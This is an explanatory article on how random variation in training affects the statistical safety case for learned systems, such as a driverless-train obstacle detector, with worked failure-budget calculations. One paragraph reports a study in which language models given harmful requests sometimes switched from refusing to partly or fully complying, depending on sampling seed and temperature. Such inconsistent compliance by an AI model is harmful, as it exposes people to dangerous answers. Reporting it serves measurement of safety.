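# Random variation in training and the statistical evidence for a safety-relevant learned system

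## Training a safety function and giving it a failure budget

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data as well as from code. Its developers choose a general mathematical model, collect examples of the task, and run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples. This step is usually called training, though railway-safety engineers call it teach-in. Several parts of training are random, so running it twice with the same data and settings usually produces models that behave somewhat differently. An assessor deciding whether such a system may protect human lives must therefore judge how good the statistical evidence is that the model going into service fails less often than a stated limit.

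One example is an obstacle detector for a driverless train. On an ordinary regional line, the driver watches the track and brakes for whatever is on it. A driverless train instead needs cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to scan the track, and software to interpret their data. The German research project safe.trAIn built a safety argument for such a detector. Zeller's (2025) keynote on the project's results, *safe.trAIn*, lists the detector's two tasks. It must find people on the track, such as workers, trespassers or playing children, and heavy obstacles that could injure the passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks, cars and other trains. The project assumed that only machine learning can do this in open country.

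### From data to a frozen model

The usual model for images is a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable values in it, called parameters or weights. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give a very simple form, with a single layer of N internal nodes:

F(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N)

The input x might hold the pixel values of a camera image, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the v, w and b are the parameters. Practical detectors stack many layers and can have millions of parameters, but the parameter values still determine the output for every input.

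Before training, a random number generator fills the parameters with starting values. The developers also need labelled examples, that is, images for which someone has recorded whether an obstacle is present and where. A loss function turns the mismatch between the network's output and the label into a single number, which is large for a bad error and close to zero for a correct answer. The most common algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

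new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss on the batch

The developers choose the step size η and stop training when the loss hardly falls any more, after many thousands of steps. Each execution of this process is called a run and produces one trained model. The training procedure is everything that shapes a run apart from chance: the source of the data, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings.

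Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, considered only systems that developers train before commissioning and then leave unchanged. They excluded systems that keep adjusting their parameters in service, which they regarded as a far more complicated problem. Testers therefore test the same frozen model that the operator installs on the train.

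### Functional safety and its four grades

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. Under the standard, engineers start with a hazard analysis, identifying the events that could cause harm and deciding what a protective function must do about each one. They then use a risk assessment to decide how dependably the function must do it. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, dependably enough to reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150. Neither step depends on what is inside the equipment. Braband and Schäbe conclude that engineers set the safety requirement for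 a learned system as they would for any other controller, treating it as a black box, and that only the rules for proving that the system meets the requirement may differ.

The requirement concerns dangerous failures, such as a detector missing a person on the track. Stopping the train for a plastic bag causes a delay, but ordinarily nobody is harmed.

IEC 61508 has four grades of dependability, the safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each has a numerical range in two units:

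| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion on which the function must act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not. The risk reduction is the inverse of the PFD. In an IEC example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A function with a risk reduction of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. Its PFD is 0.0125, which falls under SIL 1.

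The choice of unit matters a great deal for image recognition. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) considers the best image classifiers of the time, which erred more than once in 100 images. Measured per use, that is roughly where the SIL table begins. But a system that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and if every error counts as a failure, it needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in 1,000 hours. That failure rate is still a hundred times the rate at which SIL 1 begins. The calculation is harsh for obstacle detection on a train, because one obstacle appears in many consecutive images and the outcome depends on whether the detector reports it in time to brake. It is therefore more natural to treat each obstacle as one demand than to count every image.

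### A target of 1% for the obstacle detector

The safe.trAIn project also counted failures per demand, because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. Zeller reports that its target was a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1%, under the heading "overall as good as driver". European railway rules allow a developer to justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one, in this case a human driver. The 1% figure came from an earlier project on the risks of automatic train operation and from further analysis. It is less certain than it looks. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that drivers' performance at detecting obstacles is hard to quantify because researchers have published so few measurements of it.

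To make the target measurable, the project equated the PFD with one minus recall, a standard score in machine learning:

recall = TP / (TP + FN), so PFD = 1 − recall = FN / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the obstacles that the detector reported and FN (false negatives) those that it missed. A detector that misses 14 obstacles out of 2,000 has a recall of 0.993 and an estimated PFD of 0.7%. The formula does not include false alarms, so a detector could score perfectly while stopping the train at every shadow. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

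The equation also requires the obstacles in the test to resemble those on the line, in kind and in frequency. Reliability engineers call the probability distribution of demands in use the operational profile. Suppose that a frozen detector misses every person lying between the rails at night and finds everything else. If such cases make up 0.5% of the demands on one line and 3% on another, the detector's PFD is 0.5% on the first line, which meets the target, and 3% on the second, which does not.

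In the SIL table, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Meeting that figure would not be enough for the detector to qualify for a SIL, because the standard also requires measures against faults that have no numerical target.

### Two classes of fault, and a component that fits neither

IEC 61508 sorts failures by their cause. Random hardware failures come from degradation, such as a contact corroding or a capacitor drying out, and occur at unpredictable times. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) quotes a definition of a systematic failure as one that is "deterministically associated with a certain cause" and that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the process, the documentation or something similar. Software errors, wrong specifications and maintenance mistakes belong to this class.

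For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a rate and compare it with the limit for the SIL. For systematic failures, they follow prescribed methods of management, design, verification and testing, and if they have done so, the assessor treats the remaining systematic failures as negligible. Schäbe describes these lists of methods as compilations of engineers' experience, with no direct link to a probability. Lohn cites a similar position in the aviation standard DO-178C, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as engineers do for random hardware failures. Systematic failures are still not rare in practice. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation.

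A trained obstacle detector does not wear out, so its misses are not random hardware failures and look more like systematic ones. In their 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe observe that if a model errs on some data during validation, it will err again whenever the same data recur, and very probably on similar data too. Engineers fix a systematic fault by finding its cause and changing it, but a missed pedestrian may have no such cause. The code and the specification can both be correct, and the error can still arise from the joint effect of a great many parameter values that no engineer chose. It is then unclear whether an operator may commission a system that is known to react wrongly to certain inputs. Braband and Schäbe consider excluding those inputs or requiring validation without any errors, but see that the second rule would cause trouble as soon as an error turned up in service. They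 accept, with some hesitation, that one may have to tolerate errors and therefore a certain hazard rate.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) reaches much the same conclusion from a software perspective. Developers should still avoid and remove faults where they can, but some will very likely remain in a data-driven component. Since techniques exist for estimating how often these faults become active, the safety argument should include that estimate.

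### Sharing out the budget

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe proposed treating the learned component as a statistical model rather than as software in the usual sense. They compare it to a straight line fitted to data points. The slope is an estimate, and another sample from the same source would have given a slightly different one. A neural network is a far more flexible curve, but its parameters come from a sample in the same way. Teach-in, they write, "has clearly statistical aspects": the parameters are random values with some spread, the analysis must use confidence bounds as well as best estimates, and the decisions that follow will include errors at some rate. The component therefore has a failure probability, which must be included in the failure budget.

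They enter it under random failures. For a SIL 1 function the PFD must not exceed 0.1, and in their example 0.05 goes to the hardware and 0.05 to the learned algorithm. They carry the calculation through for a toy classifier with two classes, where part of the algorithm's 0.05 has to cover the uncertainty of the estimates themselves. For small probabilities the rule is a simple sum:

PFD of the hardware + PFD of the learned model ≤ limit for the function

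The safe.trAIn project planned to determine the PFD offline, from the model's recall on validation data. That recall doesn't reflect hardware faults such as a dead camera or a crashed computer, but under the rule they count towards the train's 1% limit. If they take up, say, 0.2 percentage points, the model may miss only 0.8% of the obstacles, so its recall has to reach 99.2%.

Schäbe and Shubinsky (2024), in *How to Properly Apply Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, restate and extend the scheme. A conventional safety system consists of hardware and software. A learned system also needs a training sample before it can work, so they count the sample as a third element that the proof of safety must cover. They say the data almost entirely determine how the system behaves. Because a flexible model can fit its sample well and still predict new cases badly, as many weather models do, they ask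 for a second, separate representative sample to verify the result. Erroneous decisions by the algorithm add a category of dangerous failures, but the tolerable total stays the same, so the hardware has to be better than in a conventional system.

This is sound as bookkeeping. It shows where the model's failures belong in the budget and what must compensate for them, but it leaves open the hard part, which is how to establish that the model stays within its 0.05.

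### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

A frozen network given the same image on the same computer returns the same answer every time, apart from small rounding effects. A software engineer might therefore object that giving it a random failure budget is a category mistake. The 2022 article by Braband and Schäbe is open to this objection because it calls the AI itself "not deterministic", which is wrong if taken literally about a frozen model.

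A program can have a failure probability even if nothing inside the computer is random. Schäbe and Braband (2015) had already argued this for ordinary software in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. They model a program as a fixed mapping from input sequences to outputs, a few of which are incorrect. The environment supplies the inputs at random, so the program produces incorrect outputs at random times. If the faults are independent and seldom triggered, and the environment does not change, the failures follow a Poisson process, which engineers also commonly use to model hardware breakdowns. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults was in the software from the start but took effect only when an operator happened to type a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight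 seconds.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula for the simplest case. With p(h) for the probability that the frozen model h fails on a demand from the operational profile, it reads:

p(h) = sum over all demands x of P(x) × fail(h, x)

P(x) is the probability of the demand x under the operational profile, and fail(h, x) is 1 if the model fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. Freezing the model fixes the value of fail(h, x) for every x. The assessor still does not know which demands will occur or, as Zhao stresses, all the demands that trigger a failure. The formula also shows why a good record under one operational profile does not carry over to another. The software that brought down the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 came from Ariane 4, where it had worked without error. Ariane 5 had greater sideways acceleration, which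 made inputs that were practically impossible on Ariane 4 certain to occur.

Unlike conventional software, a learned model has another source of randomness, which acts before the first demand arrives, because h itself results from a random training run. With different starting weights, or images from different days, the developers would have obtained different parameters, a different set of failing inputs and, in general, a different p(h). Braband and Schäbe were referring to this variation when they called the parameters random values. Because of it, their budget of 0.05 can be read as a limit on either the failure rate of the one model on the train or the average failure rate of all the models that the same procedure might have produced. A procedure can keep the average within 0.05 even if the model on the train exceeds it.

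## The failure rate of one trained model and of the procedure that made it

The procedure failure rate is the average of the single-model failure rate p(h) over all the runs the training procedure could produce, and r(x) is the share of those runs that fail on a particular input x.

A small example shows how they fit together. Suppose that a procedure can produce only four models, A to D, all equally likely, and that the detector meets three kinds of obstacle:

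| Obstacle | Share of demands | A | B | C | D | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing, daylight | 0.90 | finds | finds | finds | finds | 0 |
| Person lying down, night | 0.08 | finds | finds | misses | finds | 0.25 |
| Fallen tree, fog | 0.02 | finds | misses | misses | misses | 0.75 |
| p(h) | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | |

The average of p(h) over the four models is (0 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02)/4 = 0.035. Averaging r(x) over the demands gives 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75, which is also 0.035. The two always agree. If Q(h) is the probability that a run yields the model h, then

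procedure failure rate = Σ_h Q(h) p(h) = Σ_h Σ_x Q(h) P(x) fail(h, x) = Σ_x P(x) r(x)

Both sums count the same failures, once model by model and once demand by demand.

None of the four models has a failure rate of 3.5%. Model A never fails, while C fails five times as often as B or D. If r(x) is 1, every run fails on x and training again will not help, but if it is 0.25, whether a model fails on x depends on random variation in training.

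The average also depends on which random inputs vary between runs. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, treat a training algorithm as a function of the data sample and a random term that acts as the seed. A developer who keeps the data fixed and changes only the seed averages over a smaller set of possible models than one who also collects new data. The two averages can differ, so anyone who quotes a procedure's failure rate should name the inputs that varied.

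### A model drawn by lottery

Suppose half of a procedure's training runs yield good detectors, which miss 0.1% of obstacles, and half yield bad ones, which miss 3%. The highest acceptable miss rate is 1%. The maker trains once, freezes the detector and gives it to an independent tester. The tester draws 300 new obstacles from the operational profile, and the detector finds them all. Does it matter that a detector from another training run would probably have failed this test?

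Someone who thinks so could argue as follows:

1. The same procedure could just as easily have produced a detector above the limit.
2. Only chance decided which detector came out.
3. Nobody should rely on a safety function whose safety is a matter of chance.
4. So nobody should rely on this detector, whatever its test result.

The first two statements follow from the description of the lottery. The argument goes wrong in the rule about chance, which fails to distinguish between the time before the draw and the time after it. Before training, chance decided whether the detector would be safe. Once the detector is frozen, p(h) is a fixed number, either below 1% or not, and the other detectors that training could have produced don't affect it. That number is still unknown, but a test can reduce the uncertainty about it. Similarly, a factory whose resistors vary widely can still sell accurate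 ones if it measures each of them, because differences between resistors don't change the accuracy of any one of them.

The mathematics of the test reflects this. A frozen model passes n independent demands without a failure with probability

(1 − p(h))ⁿ

The formula uses only the tested model's failure rate, p(h). If p(h) is 1% or more, the chance of passing all 300 demands is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The test therefore supports the 1% limit with 95% confidence in the frequentist sense, meaning that a model at or above the limit would pass less than once in 20 such tests. This holds however the model's weights were produced. In their 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe call such testing of a frozen system the statistical approach to a safety case, and ask for a very large sample with known correct decisions.

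### When the other draws do matter

Results from other runs are indirect evidence about the model being assessed, and they can change what an assessor should believe after a test. Suppose the maker's records show that 99 runs in 100 yield bad detectors. If bad detectors miss 3% of obstacles, each has a probability of only about 0.0001 of passing the test, while a good one has a probability of 0.74. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detector is bad falls from 99% before the test to 1.4% after it passes.

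If the bad detectors miss 1.1% of obstacles, just over the limit, they pass 3.6% of the time. The frequentist statement is still correct, because few bad detectors pass, but good detectors are so rare that 83% of the detectors that pass are bad. A test with 3,000 obstacles would separate the two groups, because a good detector would miss about 3 and a bad one about 33.

The calculation assumes that the maker trained one model and tested it once. If the maker instead kept training new models until one passed, and reported only that pass, then bad models had many chances to get through, so the other training runs matter too.

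Retraining randomly draws a new model from those the procedure could produce. If the maker adds a month of images and trains again, the 300 obstacles that the old detector found are direct evidence about a model the train no longer uses. They are evidence about the new model only through what they show about the training procedure.

A test provides little evidence about kinds of input it did not include. Suppose that the tester collected all 300 obstacles in summer, and that three out of four other runs of the procedure miss fallen trees in snow. Without further information, the assessor should estimate about a 75% chance that this detector also misses them. Here r(x) from the other runs is the best evidence available, and the argument from the lottery is strong.

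Developers can easily mistake evidence about the procedure for evidence about the model. In cross-validation, a common way of estimating error, they split the data into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each without one of the parts. They test each model on the part it was not trained on and average the ten results. They then usually train the final model on all the data, so cross-validation does not test that model itself. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, ask whether this average estimates the error of the model fitted to the actual data, which matters most to someone deploying it, or the average error of the fitting algorithm over many data sets. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that, given the input values, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the final model's true error. An unusually good score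 in this setting is therefore no evidence that the final model is unusually good. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) likewise treats the score as a measure of the procedure.

The usual error bars from cross-validation can also be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, and used ten-fold cross-validation to compute intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 31% of the time because the ten tests share training data, which makes their results correlated.

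### One threshold learned from a sample

Braband and Schäbe worked out how training uncertainty enters a failure budget for a classifier simple enough to calculate by hand. It measures one number X for each object and assigns the object to the class "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and to "right" otherwise. In each class, X follows a normal distribution, with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L on the left, and m_R and σ_R on the right. To connect this with the train, let "left" mean an obstacle and "right" a clear track. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, the two error probabilities are:

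missed obstacle: α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

false alarm: β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

A higher threshold means fewer missed obstacles and more false alarms. If the developers knew m_L and σ_L, they could set z = m_L + 1.96σ_L and miss exactly 2.5% of obstacles.

In practice they have to estimate both values from n obstacles, and this is the training. Let x̄ be the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation. Because these values vary from sample to sample, Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a confidence bound on the unfavourable side. For missed obstacles, this means upper bounds for both the mean and the standard deviation. (Their text asks for this, although the signs in their printed formulas for the means are the wrong way round.) Each bound may be wrong in a share γ of all samples:

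upper bound for m_L: x̄ + t · s/√n

upper bound for σ_L: s · √((n − 1)/χ²)

Here t is the 1 − γ quantile of the t distribution and χ² is the γ quantile of the chi-squared distribution, both with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The learned algorithm has 0.05 of the budget of a SIL 1 function. The paper divides it as

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The term 2γ covers the chance that one of the two bounds is wrong. Setting the missed-obstacle probability to 0.025 at the unfavourable values and solving for the threshold gives

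z = x̄ + t · s/√n + 1.96 · s · √((n − 1)/χ²)

With 100 obstacles, the two additions come to 0.23s and 2.33s, so the threshold lies 2.56s above the sample mean. With 20 obstacles they come to 0.54s and 3.04s, or 3.58s in total. Most of the extra margin comes from uncertainty about the spread rather than about the mean.

### Two guarantees in one calculation

Each bound fails in at most 1.25% of samples, so both hold in at least 97.5%. When both hold, the model's true probability of missing an obstacle, p(h), is at most 0.025. The developers can therefore state with 97.5% frequentist confidence that p(h) ≤ 0.025 for the model they trained. Statisticians call this a conditional guarantee because it concerns the failure rate given the training that took place.

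It also gives a guarantee about the average. In the remaining 2.5% of teach-ins the model may be arbitrarily bad, but its failure rate cannot exceed 1. The procedure failure rate therefore satisfies

average of p(h) ≤ α × 1 + 1 × 2γ = α + 2γ = 0.05

Braband and Schäbe remark that their reading of γ as the probability that the true value lies outside the interval is Bayesian and needs a suitable prior. That is correct for an interval already computed from a particular sample, because in the frequentist view the true mean is then either inside or outside it, with no probability attached. The bound on the average, however, does not need a prior. It follows from the two lines of arithmetic above if "probability" refers to the whole sequence of drawing a sample, setting the threshold and meeting a new obstacle. The sum of 0.05 is therefore a valid frequentist limit on the procedure failure rate,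 but not on p(h) for the model on the train.

If the average is all that matters, the margin is far larger than necessary. For normal data, the exact average follows from the fact that

(X − x̄) / (s · √(1 + 1/n))

has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom when X is a new obstacle. Suppose that the developers ignore the uncertainty and simply insert their estimates, setting the threshold at x̄ + 1.96s. With n = 20, the average failure rate is 0.0355 instead of the intended 0.025. The naive method does break its promise, but it still stays within 0.05. To bring the average to exactly 0.05, the threshold need only lie 1.77s above the sample mean. A Bayesian using the standard non-informative prior for the normal distribution arrives at the same 1.77s, so for this guarantee the two schools agree.

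### What the margin buys and what it costs

The table compares four thresholds for n = 20. Its false-alarm figures rest on three assumptions: clear-track readings have the same spread as obstacle readings, the clear-track mean is five standard deviations higher, and the sample estimates are exactly right.

| Threshold above the sample mean | Average failure rate over teach-ins | Teach-ins that yield p(h) above 0.025 | False alarms |
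|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77s (average of 0.05) | 0.05 | 72% | 0.06% |
| 1.96s (estimates inserted directly) | 0.0355 | 53% | 0.12% |
| about 3.0s (exact conditional bound) | 0.004 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 3.58s (separate bounds for mean and spread) | 0.0012 | under 0.5% | 7.8% |

With the threshold at 1.77s, the average miss rate is exactly the permitted 5%, but individual models vary widely. About 39% of training runs produce a model that misses more than 5% of obstacles. Moving the threshold to 3.58s almost rules out such a model, but it also causes false alarms on nearly 8% of clear-track readings, more than a hundred times as many as before.

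Some of those false alarms could be avoided without lowering the intended confidence. Braband and Schäbe used separate bounds for the mean and the spread to keep the computation simple, and together these are stricter than 97.5% confidence requires. A single joint bound achieves 97.5% confidence at about 3.0s, and false alarms fall to 2.3%. Increasing the sample to 100 obstacles lowers the requirement to 2.56s even with separate bounds, and false alarms to 0.7%.

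The guarantee an operator needs depends on how many draws from the training procedure are in its fleet. If 200 trains carry copies of one frozen model, the operator needs the conditional guarantee, because a single bad draw would give all 200 trains a bad detector. The average guarantee is more useful to an authority that approves many separately trained systems under the same rule. Some of those systems will have failure rates above 0.05, but the expected average over all approvals will not be above 0.05.

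### Beyond the normal distribution

The two guarantees can differ much more than in this example. Bian and Barber study methods that surround a model's numerical prediction with an interval meant to contain the true value. An interval fails if the true value lies outside it. The usual guarantee is that the probability of failure, averaged over training samples and new cases, is at most α. In the worst case they describe, a share α of training samples yields intervals that always fail, and the rest yield intervals that never do. With α = 0.05, the average guarantee would still hold even though one developer in 20 would have a model whose intervals always fail.

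Whether a method can exclude this depends largely on how it uses the data. In the split conformal method, developers train a model on one part of the data, measure its errors on another part and set the width of the interval from those errors. The held-out part is direct evidence about the finished model, and a conditional guarantee follows for any training algorithm, random or not. Bian and Barber quote the result: with n₁ held-out cases, the failure rate of the model at hand stays below

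α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n₁))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 held-out cases, the limit is 0.089. Two related methods, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, use every example for training as well as for setting the interval. Bian and Barber prove that without further assumptions neither can exclude the worst case, even though both guarantee a bound on the average. One assumption that helps, as *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) states in its title, is stability, which means roughly that removing one training example hardly changes the prediction.

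In the obstacle example, the conditional guarantee takes many more obstacles than the average one if the developers no longer assume a normal distribution. Suppose they set the threshold at the largest reading among n obstacles. A new obstacle is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 readings, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1) on average. Nineteen obstacles are enough to bring that average to 0.05. The conditional guarantee requires that p(h) exceed 0.025 with probability at most 0.025. p(h) exceeds 0.025 only if all n readings fall below the point that 2.5% of obstacles exceed, which happens with probability 0.975ⁿ. Getting that probability down to 0.025 takes 146 obstacles. Such thresholds are called tolerance limits and date to work by Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

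With the normal distribution, 20 obstacles were enough for either guarantee, but there were more false alarms. Schäbe and Shubinsky explain that such a model has an advantage because the sample mean and standard deviation contain all the information in normally distributed data. A developer who applies a flexible learning method to the same data loses this advantage. However, the guarantee depends on how well the normal distribution fits the data. At 3.58 standard deviations, the calculation relies on the shape of the tail, where a sample of 20 will almost never contain a reading.

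### The challenge of the two-dimensional points

Braband and Schäbe called their example academic because they assumed they knew the true model. Their 2020 paper closes with a problem that drops this assumption. A developer receives n points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. The developer does not know the rule that determines the classes, but has some control over the number of points and may choose any learning method. The decision is safety-related. The problem is to find the assumptions under which the developer can give a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard such as IEC 61508, and a way to check those assumptions in practice. Braband and Schäbe argue that if nobody can solve this for points in a plane, at least some classes of learning algorithm should not be used in safety functions.

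In 2021, Siemens ran a student competition that posed the problem as a game between two players. The assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws n random points, and labels those inside the region red and the others green. The safety expert must then supply a classifier and an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point, and must justify every assumption. Calling a red point green is the dangerous error, as with a signal. The competition description suggests that a bound of 0.001 or lower could be enough for safety-related uses. The bound applies to p(h), the failure rate of the submitted classifier.

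The conditions were easier than on any railway, because all labels were correct, the classes did not overlap, and new points came from the same distribution as the old ones. But none of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that reached 0.001, and in more than half the cases the classifier did worse on new data than its team had estimated. *Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the summary of one entry, from RWTH Aachen. The team trained a neural network with a loss function that penalised dangerous errors more heavily, and had it choose the safer class when it was uncertain. The team estimated upper limits of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% for the three data sets and called them reliable "though not guaranteed".

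Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a more developed answer in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells. For each cell, they estimated the probability that the next point falls there and, by sampling many points within the cell, the share that the network misclassifies. They multiplied the two and summed the products over all cells to estimate p(h). The estimate was 0.00489, with an upper bound of 0.0049 at 97.5% confidence, about five times the target.

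Even that figure depends on six stated assumptions, including that the available data represent the operational profile and that all points in a cell have the same true label. The most delicate assumption is that the network's own majority vote is correct in cells without data, so a region where the network is consistently wrong counts as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist. The same network misclassified 1.8% of the points in an ordinary test, nearly four times the claimed bound. The published bound of 0.0049 is also inconsistent with the printed variance of 0.000004. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives about 0.009. It gives 0.0049 only if the printed figure is already the standard deviation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System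 Assurance* (2021) develops the method further and keeps the challenge as its running example.

The lottery suggests a simpler answer that needs no assumption about the shape of the region. The safety expert freezes the classifier and asks the assessor for 3,000 new labelled points. If the classifier gets all of them right, its misclassification probability is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence in the frequentist sense. Braband and Schäbe consider such testing feasible where automatic data collection is easy. The test meets the challenge only if the developer can obtain that many fresh points and the classifier makes no mistake on them. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.0049 would classify all 3,000 points correctly about four times in ten million.

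## Where the randomness in training comes from

The procedure failure rate is an average over random inputs, so it depends on what those inputs are and how strongly each one changes the trained model.

### How chance enters a run

Some randomness comes from collecting the data, and no random seed controls it. The developers of an obstacle detector film the track on some days and not on others, and each collection of images gives a different loss function. Researchers with a single data set imitate this variation by bootstrapping, which means drawing n examples with replacement from their original n. Some examples then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.

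Training then starts from random weights. A common rule draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the node. The weights must differ from one another, because nodes that start out identical receive identical gradients and never learn different things.

The order of the data is another source of randomness. Before each pass through the data, called an epoch, the program shuffles the examples and divides them into batches, and the order determines which gradient each step follows. Many programs also use augmentation, which randomly crops or mirrors each image so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same one twice.

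Some methods add noise on purpose. Dropout switches off a random selection of nodes at every step. Flow matching, a way of training image generators, mixes fresh Gaussian noise into its loss at every step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes rounding some gradients up or down at random, which halves the data the processors must exchange.

Seeds can fix all these choices except the data sample, but they cannot fix rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum for a gradient among hundreds of units and, in its fastest mode, adds each partial result as soon as it is ready. The units finish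 in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one such operation.

### Randomness after training

A frozen obstacle detector makes no random choices in service, but a language model usually does. The language model computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one.

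In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied how this affects refusals by giving 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature 1, it changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of them. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to GPU rounding and inconsistent labelling. These figures include changes between refusal and partial compliance, so they don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers.

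Each of the four models came from a single training run, so the experiment does not show how a retrained model would behave. For a model that samples its answers, fail(h, x) is a probability between 0 and 1 rather than exactly 0 or 1. The formula for p(h) still holds, and so does the test with n independent demands, as long as the tester uses the same temperature as the operator and lets the sampling seed vary.

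Rounding can also differ when the trained system is in use, for example when the software processes more images at once. Low-level routines called batch-invariant kernels prevent this but slow the system down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a test in which a language model gave identical output 1,000 times, with about 61.5% lower throughput. Later engineering cut the reduction to about 34%.

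### Why small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it again with the same random choices, but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both finished at about 90%. When the researchers repeated this 100 times, changing a different weight each time, pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied.

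A loss function with a single weight shows how so small a change can matter. Take L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, and a ridge between them at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent follows the rule

new w = w + 0.1 × (w − w³)

Close to the ridge, w³ is negligible and each step multiplies w by 1.1. Two runs that start at 10⁻¹⁰ and −10⁻¹⁰ settle near 1 and −1 after about 270 steps. With the bowl-shaped loss w²/2, each step would multiply w by 0.9 and the difference between the runs would shrink toward zero.

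A linear classifier has a bowl-shaped loss of this kind. When Summers and Dinneen changed single bits in linear classifiers, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the variation back.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when in training this sensitivity occurs. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly and trained both with identical random choices. At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to send the two networks to different minima, with higher loss on the straight line between them. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, so the example with one weight explains why runs diverge but not how fast. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly made training less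 sensitive but did not remove the effect at the start.

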